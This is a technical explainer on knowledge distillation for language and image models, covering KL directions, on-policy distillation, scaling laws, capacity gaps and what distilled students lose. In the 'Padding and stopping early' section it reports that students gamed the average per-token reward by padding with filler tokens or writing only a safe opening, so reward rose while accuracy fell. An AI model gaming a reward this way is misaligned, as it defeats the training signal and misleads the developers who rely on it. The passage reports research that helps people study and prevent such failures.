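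$$-\sum_a q(a \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $p$ is the student's. This is cross-entropy again. It equals the KL divergence from teacher to student plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so lowering one lowers the other. Both models must use the same vocabulary.

If the teacher provides only text, the student can train on the teacher's responses. The sum then reduces to a single term, $-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, for the token that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* notes that this has the same goal as matching the probabilities. If the teacher opens 70% of its replies with "Sorry" and 30% with "Thanks", a student trained on enough of them will learn those proportions, but it needs many replies to learn what it could have learned from one set of probabilities.

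In both methods, the student trains on text it did not write. When it runs on its own, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of departing from anything the teacher would write, the student has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand tokens. Its training contains no example of how to recover. According to Song and Zheng, the cumulative error can in the worst case grow with the square of the response's length. Thinking Machines compare this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

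### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so engineers have to choose which model comes first. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities and reverse KL over the student's:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

A student that could copy its teacher perfectly would bring both to zero. The choice matters when the student is too small for that.

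Suppose a teacher model answers customers who ask how to change a delivery address. It tells 60% of them to use the website and 39% to phone, and gives the other 1% a muddled mixture of the two. Suppose also that a small student model can either learn one of these answers well or learn both and often muddle them.

| | Website | Phone | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 39% | 1% | | |
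| Student that learns both | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student that learns one | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Forward KL favours the student that learns both answers, because it heavily penalises the other student for almost never giving an answer that the teacher gives 39% of the time. Reverse KL favours the student that learns one answer, because it penalises the muddled replies but barely penalises the missing phone answer. That student is clearly better for a customer. The missing answers would matter more if the company wanted varied training examples or several ideas for a slogan.

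Reverse KL has another limitation when training uses only tokens that the student has sampled. If the student never produces the phone answer, training can't reward it. Developers therefore often train the student on the teacher's responses first, to introduce new behaviour, and then use reverse KL. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a student with 4 billion weights first learns from 20,000 solutions by a larger Qwen3 model, with forward KL and ordinary cross-entropy in equal parts. It then writes four responses to each of 50,000 other prompts and trains on those responses with reverse KL.

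Distillation usually pairs forward KL with text the teacher wrote and reverse KL with text the student wrote, because each divergence is easy to estimate from that text. The direction of the divergence and the source of the text can still be chosen separately. Song and Zheng describe a method called GKD that varies both the direction and the share of responses that the student writes.

### On-policy distillation

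On-policy distillation solves the chess problem by having the teacher mark the student's own games. Its usual objective is the reverse KL at each position, added up over responses that the student writes:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \|\ q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In each training step of the version that Thinking Machines used, the student writes responses to a batch of prompts and records the probability it gave each token. The teacher then computes its own probability for the same tokens. Each token's reward is the teacher's log probability minus the student's. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If the teacher gives it 90%, the reward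 is +0.59.

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a whole solution as right or wrong, so it doesn't show where a wrong solution failed. Here the teacher scores every token. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan as arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalizes the tokens that begin the misguided phrases. It barely penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from what came before.

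Scoring the responses takes relatively little compute because the small model generates them, which is the slow step, the large model scores each one in a single pass, and training can use unfinished responses.

But a negative reward on one token does not identify a better one. As Song and Zheng explain, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them, so the score of a good token that the student considers very unlikely barely rises. Comparing the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position fixes this but takes a lot of memory. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, a 10,000-token response requires a billion probabilities from each model. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, describe a compromise that compares only the student's most probable tokens. They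 also found that on-policy distillation can fail completely with a stronger teacher, for reasons discussed in the next section.

### What distillation saves

Distillation was originally meant to reduce the computation needed to run a model. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognition networks of the kind then used for voice search on Android phones. One network identified 58.9% of short slices of speech correctly, and all ten together identified 61.1%. A single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8%, preserving more than 80% of the gain with a tenth of the computation. In 2019, Sanh and colleagues applied distillation to the language model BERT and described the result, DistilBERT, as "smaller, faster, cheaper and lighter".

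More recently, developers have also used distillation to reduce the computing time that training takes. The flagship models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family went through four stages of training after pre-training, including two with reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that distilling the small models from larger ones took a tenth of the GPU hours of those four stages and gave better results. In a comparison from the report, reprinted by Thinking Machines, a model that had already learned from teachers' responses scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

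Distillation also improved the models' chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. This is some evidence against the concern that copying a teacher overly narrows the range of solutions a student can produce.

Thinking Machines reproduced the saving with an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Training on teacher-written solutions to 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on AIME'24. They estimate that reaching 70% in the same way would take about 2 million prompts, while on-policy distillation reached it with about 77,000. On-policy distillation used nine times less compute if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about thirty times less if generating them is included. The size of the saving is uncertain because nobody ran the training on 2 million prompts, and because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so ten percentage points correspond to three of them.

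On-policy distillation also narrowed the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. At rank 32, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after training on the teacher's solutions and by 6% after on-policy distillation.

Other developers have since adopted the method. Li and colleagues list MiMo and GLM-5, both from 2026, among the models trained with on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for Alibaba's small image-and-text models, which train first on the teachers' responses and then on their own responses.

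None of these figures includes the computation used to train the teacher. Leaving it out is fair when a suitable teacher already exists, but distillation may still need more computation than ordinary training because the teacher has to run. Lanzillotta and colleagues used teachers of three sizes to train small GPT models on books. Distillation made better use of the data each time, but with two of the three teachers it needed more computation than ordinary training to reach the same quality.

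### Replacing pre-training, and teachers from other tasks

Distillation can also replace most of a student's pre-training. He, Sun and colleagues (2022) tried this for image networks in *Knowledge Distillation as Efficient Pre-training*. They had the student match the teacher's features instead of its logits, because engineers discard the output layer when they move a network to a new task. The teacher had more features than the student, so they first used a fixed mathematical method to compress the teacher's features to the same number as the student's. A trainable conversion layer worked less well, since that layer could learn part of what the student was supposed to learn.

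The student, trained on a tenth of the ImageNet photographs and none of their labels, did better on new classification tasks than the same network pre-trained in the usual way on all of ImageNet. Across three types of task, the method matched ordinary pre-training with a tenth of the data and a fifth of the time. It would suit a company that needs an unusual network design with no published pre-trained weights.

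The teacher may also have learned a different task from the student's. Lanzillotta and colleagues took networks pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet, trained only a new output layer for each of six tasks, and used them to teach students. In five of the six tasks, students did better with distillation than with training on the labels. Students trained on 1,020 flower photographs in 102 classes reached 41.4% accuracy with a teacher and 35.8% without one. The exception was the largest dataset, 75,750 photographs of food, where the teacher scored only 70.8%. Students there reached 81.8% from the labels but 75.1% from the teacher.

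Weak teachers can also harm students that have already been trained. In *Practical Insights into Knowledge Distillation for Pre-Trained Models*, Alballa and Canini (2024) trained ten image networks on different parts of CIFAR-10, then used each one as a teacher for every other. With standard settings, teachers less accurate than their students often made the students worse, particularly when distillation used the students' original training data.

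On the flower photographs, the teacher scored 86.6%, more than twice its student's score. A company with so few examples should use the teacher directly if it can afford to run it. The company's unlabelled archive strengthens the case for distillation, because the teacher can provide soft labels for all 200,000 messages.

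## Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Suppose the company could use either of two large models to teach its small sorter. One sorts 90% of messages correctly and the other 93%. The student may learn less from the more accurate model. Researchers use the term "capacity gap" for this effect, in which a teacher that is stronger beyond some point produces a worse student.

### The distillation scaling law

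Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the capacity gap in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, trained on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. Some models served as teachers, and others learned to match the teachers' full probabilities. From 697 measurements, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%:

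$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses on real text. The student has $N_S$ weights and trains on $D_S$ tokens, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss it would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are fitted constants.

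The student's loss is therefore the teacher's loss plus a shortfall. The last bracket reduces the shortfall as the student gets larger or sees more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher. The two factors before it increase the shortfall as the teacher improves. If the teacher is much worse than the student would have been on its own, their product is close to zero and the student ends up at the teacher's level.

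With the published constants, the law gives these losses for a student with 198 million weights trained on 128 billion tokens:

| Weights in the teacher | Teacher's loss | Shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 546 million | 2.52 | 0.03 | 2.54 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 0.20 | 2.45 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 0.46 | 2.47 |

Ordinary training would give 2.48, so the student does worse with the smallest teacher than with none. The better of the other two teachers is ahead by 0.25, but the student's shortfall against it is 0.26 larger, so the student ends up slightly worse. That 0.01 difference is within the law's margin of error, but in their experiments Busbridge and colleagues also saw students get worse as teachers improved, which is stronger evidence.

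### A gap in learning ability

The only property of the teacher that appears in the law is its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly are equally good if they reach the same loss. In a test on an artificial puzzle, Busbridge and colleagues kept the teacher's size fixed and trained it on more data, and beyond some point its students got worse. They conclude that the "capacity gap", though its name suggests a difference in size, is a gap in learning ability, which includes both what a network can represent and how well training finds it.

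Their mathematical explanation works even for very simple models. Suppose the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and a model's capacity is limited so that the squares of its weights add up to at most 1. A small teacher that can use only $x_1$ gives it a weight of 1. A larger teacher uses both inputs, gives each a weight of about 0.71, and is more accurate. A student that can use only $x_1$ would copy the correct weight of 1 from the small teacher, but 0.71 from the large one, because the large teacher lowered its weight on $x_1$ to make room for $x_2$, which the student cannot use.

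Researchers have proposed several ways around the gap. One is to stop training the teacher early. Another is to distil in stages, with a large model teaching a medium-sized one that then teaches the small one. A third is to raise the temperature, but Busbridge and colleagues got the best students at a temperature of 1 for every size they tried. They suspect that earlier studies favoured higher temperatures because those studies trained on the same data repeatedly.

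The best teacher also depends on the student. For a fixed number of tokens, a larger student needs a teacher with a lower loss. If the computing budget also has to cover training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

### When ordinary training does better

According to the law, distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only if the student's compute or data stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size.

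The threshold exists because the advantage of distillation shrinks with more data. With the 7.75-billion-weight teacher, the law gives the small student a loss of 2.54 after 4 billion tokens, against 2.79 for ordinary training. After 128 billion tokens, the losses are 2.47 and 2.48. After a trillion tokens, which is beyond the range of the experiments, ordinary training has the lower loss, at 2.42 against 2.44.

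Given enough data, distillation from the best possible teacher reaches the same loss as ordinary training, and distillation from any other teacher does worse. Distillation changes how the student learns, but not how many weights it has or what it can represent.

The condition about the teacher exists because a large teacher takes a lot of computing to train and run. Training a network on a token takes about three times as much computing as running it on that token. The large teacher has 39 times as many weights as the student, so running it on every token raises the computing per token from about 3 times what it takes to run the student to about 42 times. With the same computing, ordinary training could cover 14 times as many tokens. If the computing budget must also cover training the teacher, ordinary training is at least as good at every budget Busbridge and colleagues considered. Training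 a teacher for a single student is a waste, but a teacher that serves customers or trains a whole family of students can be worth training.

These results come from language models trained from scratch on text with little repetition, and the researchers are not certain that they hold when the teacher provides only text. The results also seem to conflict with Beyer and colleagues' finding that image classifiers benefited from very long distillation. Busbridge and colleagues cannot explain the difference, but they note that the image models were trained many times on the same small set of pictures. The company's student would also be trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 messages, and the teacher already exists, so distillation is probably still a good choice.

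### Long reasoning and small students

The learnability gap is a similar effect in models that learn to reason by copying a teacher's written solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared training on long solutions, with a lot of checking and reconsidering, with training on short ones. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-weight teacher with those from a 3-billion-weight one. The table shows the differences in the Qwen students' average scores on five tests, in percentage points.

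| Weights in the student | Long minus short solutions | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights learned more from short solutions, and the Llama students followed the same pattern. The evidence for smaller teachers is weaker, because they were better only for students with up to 1.5 billion weights and some of the differences are tiny. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

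A small student may learn less from a stronger teacher partly because it lacks knowledge. A 1.5-billion-weight model that had specialised in mathematics showed a much smaller gap in results between training on long and short solutions than a general model of the same size. Training on long solutions or a large teacher's solutions mainly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but", so a small student may pick up the style of careful reasoning without being able to do the reasoning.

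The proposed remedy is to mix long and short solutions. A 3-billion-weight student scored 40.3% when trained on long solutions, 43.4% when trained on short ones and 45.9% when trained on a mixture with one long solution for every four short ones. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because this ratio was the best of several that Li, Yue and colleagues compared on the same tests.

Later results are mixed. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a study in which even a small amount of long reasoning sharply lowered small students' performance. It also cites work on teachers interpolated between a model that reasons at length and one that doesn't. Students typically did best with a teacher somewhere in the middle.

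### When on-policy distillation fails

A stronger teacher can also fail in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text the student wrote, even though the student never has to copy a solution beyond its abilities. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried two teachers on a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. The first was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second, a 7-billion-weight model from the same family as the student, scored slightly higher than the first, but the student did not improve at all when trained with it.

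They identify two conditions for success. The teacher must reason similarly to the student, which they measure by how often the two models' most probable tokens match. The teacher must also have learned something the student's training did not cover. The 7-billion-weight model had the same training as the student, so its higher score probably reflected a better fit to the same material.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results. The student was a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model that had only been pre-trained. It averaged 28.1% on seven mathematics tests after learning from a teacher of the same size, which averaged 50.2%, but only 26.7% after learning from a 4-billion-weight teacher, which averaged 65.4%. The text says the larger teacher's student stayed near 2% on one competition, but the results table gives 13.5% for what seems to be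 the same run, so the modest difference in averages is safer to rely on.

When the student was instead a 1.7-billion-weight model that had already been trained further, the larger teacher produced a slightly better student, which averaged 34.4% on four tests, compared with 33.4% with the smaller teacher. The two students were the same size, which again suggests that the gap depends on what a student is ready to learn.

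### Why improbable tokens stay improbable

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, explain one way in which training breaks down. On-policy distillation normally minimises the reverse KL. With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, each training step changes the score of token $k$ in proportion to

$$p_k\Big(\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

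Because of the factor $p_k$ in front, a token's score barely rises when the student gives it almost no probability, however much probability the teacher gives it. With forward KL, the change is $q_k - p_k$, which is large whenever the teacher gives a token much more probability than the student does.

Suppose a reply is complete and the student should stop. Models stop by producing a special end marker, but this student and its teacher use different markers:

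| Next token | Student | Teacher | Change with reverse KL | Change with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's end marker | 90% | 1% | −0.32 | −0.89 |
| More text | 9.99% | 4% | +0.32 | −0.06 |
| Teacher's end marker | 0.01% | 95% | +0.001 | +0.95 |

Forward KL would teach the student the teacher's new marker. Reverse KL instead makes the student more likely to keep writing, even though it already does so more often than the teacher would. The usual version of on-policy distillation scores only the tokens the student writes, and the student would write the teacher's marker about once in 10,000 tries.

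Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when Qwen3-8B taught a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model that used a different end marker. The student's replies grew longer and became repetitive, and fewer of them finished within the length limit. The problem didn't show in the usual measure of progress, because the two models' most probable tokens still agreed closely, which the researchers call spurious agreement. The models agreed because the teacher would also have gone on repeating. In the researchers' tests, the teacher rarely repeated itself when starting from the original question, but did so more often when continuing student text that had begun to repeat.

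Giving both models the same end marker, or leaving the marker out of training, prevented the collapse. Most mismatches are less harmful. According to Zhang and colleagues, a collapse like this occurs when the teacher gives nearly all its probability to a token that the response needs but the student can't produce.

A mismatch at one position can also disturb others, because all positions share the same weights. When the researchers updated the model for one token at a time, that token's probability almost always moved in the direction of the reward. In ordinary training, where each update covers many tokens, this happened only about half the time.

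This may help explain the failure that Li, Zuo and colleagues saw. Their unsuccessful teacher gave correct solutions higher average rewards than wrong ones about as reliably as their successful teacher did. They suspect, but have not tested, that its rewards for individual tokens pulled the weights in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues' 4-billion-weight teacher had a more basic fault, because it gave the student's wrong solutions higher average rewards than its correct ones. Checking whether a teacher gives correct solutions higher average rewards would therefore catch some unsuitable teachers, but not all.

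### Padding and stopping early

Wang and colleagues describe another failure, related to response length. If training uses the average reward per token, a student can raise its average without solving more problems. For example, if a wrong solution has 100 tokens with an average reward of −0.5, adding 900 filler tokens with a reward of 0 raises the average to −0.05. A student can also learn to write only a safe opening, such as a restatement of the problem. Both happened in their experiments, and accuracy fell while the average reward rose.

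Long responses cause problems even without padding, because the teacher has to judge text that looks less and less like its own. Li, Zuo and colleagues let the teacher take over from the student partway through a solution. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. Training worked best when responses were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable late in training when the limit was 10,000 or more.

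### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to train the student on the teacher's responses first, as many developers already do. Li, Zuo and colleagues did this with 200,000 responses from a 4-billion-weight teacher, and the student then did better throughout on-policy training than the student they compared it with. It also received more training in total, which may explain part of the gain.

The researchers also got better results with questions from the teacher's own training. Even rewording the instructions to match the teacher's usual format helped. But training on the teacher's questions alone made the student's answers less varied, so they suggest mixing in other questions.

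Zhang and colleagues use reverse KL by default and switch to forward KL where the student is unlikely to learn otherwise. At each position, they take the smallest set of tokens that makes up 90% of the teacher's probability. They switch if the student gives these tokens less than 20% in total. They also switch if more than 30% of the teacher's probability within the set is on tokens to which the student gives less than a sixth of the probability that the teacher does. Switching this way raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points on mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points on programming, although most of the programming gain came from one of three tests. Training steps took 2.5% to 6.8% longer. Using forward KL at every position did not work better.

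Wang and colleagues limit extreme rewards instead, which adds almost no computing. They either cut off rewards beyond a fixed limit or compress them with

$$\mathrm{sign}(r)\,\log(1+|r|)$$

which turns a reward of −22.5 into about −3.2. With the smaller teacher, compression raised the student's average from 28.1% to 30.4%, while cutting off extremes raised it only to 28.6%. With the larger teacher, cutting off extremes worked better, raising the average from 26.7% to 28.1%, while compression had almost no effect. The company would need to try both.

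Even with these remedies, a student can remain far below its teacher, as Wang and colleagues' student did when it had only been pre-trained. A different paper also called *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, by Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), measured how much a teacher could help a student without changing the student's weights. Where the two models preferred different tokens, the researchers replaced the student's token with the teacher's and let the student continue writing. With about 408 replacements per solution, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. About 25 replacements at the positions of strongest disagreement raised it above 50%.

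The student could therefore make good use of the teacher's corrections, but on-policy training passed on only some of them. By the end of training, the student agreed with the teacher at about 35% of the positions where they had originally disagreed, and new disagreements had appeared elsewhere. Greater agreement did not reliably bring greater accuracy, so a company using this method should also measure accuracy, response length and the share of finished responses during training.

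### Students that surpass their teachers

A student can also outperform its teacher. The clearest cases are self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same design, and weak-to-strong generalization, where a weaker model teaches a stronger one.

In the previous section, Lanzillotta and colleagues saw a 2.1-point gain from self-distillation with the full set of photographs. The teacher had trained on the labels, so the student probably surpassed it by about that much. The likely reasons are steadier targets and less fitting of accidental details.

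A language model can also learn from its own solutions if someone removes the wrong ones. In Li, Yue and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model scored 39.4% after training on its own filtered solutions and 39.7% after training on those of a model 24 times its size. The filter adds information the model lacked about which of its answers were right.

In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, students outperformed their teachers, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization, when the student was larger and distillation data was limited. With more data, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. A larger student can represent everything its teacher does, including the mistakes, and with enough examples it learns to reproduce them. The researchers do not explain why the student is better before that point. Their scaling law cannot describe this case because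 it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher.

On-policy training can also erase a student's advantage over its teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its own earlier version as the teacher. The model fell back almost exactly to the earlier version's level.

A student that surpasses its teacher might still have done better without distillation. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments on food photographs, students beat their weak teacher but did worse than students trained on the true labels. Some apparent gains over the teacher are also too small to trust. One of Wang and colleagues' students scored 44.4% on a competition where its teacher scored 41.9%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30, and it did not clearly beat the teacher on the other three tests.

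If the company later uses its current sorter to teach a larger model, the new model may do better than the sorter for a while during training. But if training continues until the two models agree, the new model may repeat the sorter's mistakes while costing more to run. The company should therefore decide when to stop training by testing the new model on messages that clerks have labelled.

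## What distilled models lose that average scores hide

Suppose the company's teacher sorts 93% of the test messages correctly and its student 90%. The two could give the same answer on 97% of messages if the student makes all the teacher's mistakes and a few of its own, but on only 83% if they never fail on the same message. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how closely the student's behaviour matches its teacher's, which researchers call fidelity.

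### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the first careful demonstration that a student can be accurate without closely matching its teacher. They measured agreement, the share of test inputs for which teacher and student choose the same class. When a small network learned handwritten digits from a teacher of the same design, agreement passed 99%. On CIFAR-100, a larger teacher and student, again of the same design, agreed on fewer than 80% of the test photographs, even after the researchers added artificial photographs to the student's training set. The extra photographs increased agreement but made the student less accurate. Without them, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, so copying the teacher perfectly would have lowered its accuracy.

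When the teacher was a group of three networks, students that copied it more closely were slightly more accurate, because the group was much better than a single network. But the best agreement with a group of five was only 86%, and students trained by a different teacher often agreed with that group nearly as much. Much of the 86% probably came from both models being right.

A lack of capacity can't explain low agreement when the student and teacher have the same design, and more training data helped only slightly. Stanton and colleagues trace the problem to optimization, since students failed to match their teachers even on the photographs they trained on. Training from a random start can find a good network, but it rarely finds the teacher's. In a simplified test with 20-layer networks, agreement on the training photographs was 79% after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own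 weights would give perfect agreement, so the researchers started students from a mixture of those weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, training settled on a different solution. At 37.5%, agreement reached nearly 100%.

Fidelity, or how closely a student model agrees with its teacher, matters more when examples are scarce. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the more a student agreed with its teacher, the more it gained from distillation, a link they consider important for small datasets. Agreement never reached 100% in their experiments either.

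For language models, the link between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance is weak. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. On 12 of 14 tests of mathematics and common sense, agreement with the teacher had no reliable connection with student performance. On the other two, more agreement went with worse performance. Similarity between the student's and teacher's written solutions did not predict performance either. Ramesh and colleagues take this as a sign that students can gain accuracy without adopting the teacher's reasoning. However, their main measure of similarity counts shared wording, and two solutions can take the same steps in different words.

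A company that cares only about accuracy might ignore all this, unless it also uses the student's probabilities, for example to send every message with a confidence below 70% to a clerk. That works only if the student is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments with groups of networks as teachers, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

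### Copying the style of an answer

In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers estimated that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built imitations from GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

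Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20 to 15 after it was trained on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT scored 31. The imitations had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did too in 13% of cases before training and 81% after, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The crowd workers lacked the expertise and time to check confident, well-organised answers, and GPT-4 showed the same tendencies when it acted as the judge.

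Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training and that modest fine-tuning mainly changes how it expresses that knowledge. Training it to give answers it does not know may even teach it to guess. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. The same model scored 27 after training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Sorting messages is also a narrow task, so this result is encouraging for the company's sorter, but less so for its reply-drafting assistant.

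Newer students still copy their teachers' style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used words such as logical connectors about as often as R1 did. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether six students of R1 had also learned when to think for longer, using the time people needed for each problem as a measure of difficulty. The length of R1's reasoning had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times, compared with 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for versions of the student models that were instruction-tuned without distillation.

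The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as those versions. But their average accuracy was higher, at 90.0% against 85.7%, so they had learned more than a writing style. According to Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, DeepSeek built several of these students from versions without instruction tuning. Those starting models may never have scored 0.53, so the comparison doesn't quite show the same models before and after distillation.

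### Results outside the training subject

Reasoning students do improve at mathematics, but their other abilities do not always improve too. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics in two ways. One version copied correct solutions by a 32-billion-weight teacher, and the other used reinforcement learning on the same problems. The table gives average scores on four tests in each area.

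| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After distillation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Even the middle column hides a loss, because distillation raised the score on a planning test from 10.7 to 68.6 but lowered one on programming from 29.7 to 21.9. Among the other tasks, the score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3. The largest proportional drop, from 35.7 to 2.3, was on a test for spotting made-up information. Such tests usually require a yes or no answer, so guessing should score about 50. The model was therefore probably failing to answer in the expected form. Poor settings may also have contributed, as Joshi and colleagues found for other cases of forgetting.

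Several studies found that distillation in one subject improved performance in others. In *SimOPD* (2026), students that learned mathematics by on-policy distillation improved on school science, graduate-level science and a multidisciplinary test, under every version of the method the researchers used. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), distillation on mathematics alone raised a science research score from 1.7 to 5.0, which is still very low. In *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025), distillation on mathematics improved programming, and vice versa.

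These results conflict less with Huan and colleagues' findings than they appear to, because most come from other reasoning subjects, where Huan and colleagues' distilled model also improved on average. Its heaviest losses were on non-reasoning tasks, such as spotting made-up information and following instructions, which the studies that reported gains mostly did not test.

What a distilled model loses also depends on the text its teacher writes. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on long solutions in which the teacher checked its own work improved the model's results in other subjects. Training on short solutions without such checks made the model overfit to the puzzles, and its score on a mathematics test fell to 11%.

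A student can even get worse at unfamiliar problems in the subject it is studying. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compared training methods on several reasoning models. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Training method | Familiar kinds of problem | Unfamiliar mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 51.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80.8 | 39.4 |
| Distillation, forward KL | 84.1 | 43.8 |
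| Distillation, reverse KL | 81.8 | 44.4 |
| Distillation, Jensen–Shannon | 80.7 | 51.8 |
| Distillation, skewed KL | 82.0 | 52.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.9 | 53.6 |

Anyone choosing by the first column would pick forward KL, which lowered the model's score on unfamiliar mathematics by 8.1 points. The Jensen–Shannon and skewed versions avoided nearly all of that loss. Both compare a model with a mixture of the two models' probabilities instead of with the other model directly. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 0.01%, the log ratio in reverse KL is log(0.5/0.0001), or 8.5. Against an even mixture, it is log(0.5/0.25), or 0.69. Song and Zheng explain that mixing moderates extreme ratios, which limits how much a single disagreement can change the weights. However, a Llama student of R1 still lost 2.2 points with skewed KL.

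*Beyond Imitation* (2026) suggests that matching a teacher at every token makes a student memorise the phrasing of one subject. Its remedy is to train only on the part of a solution from the first error onwards. Students trained this way kept much more of their reasoning ability in other subjects.

### Facts and confidence

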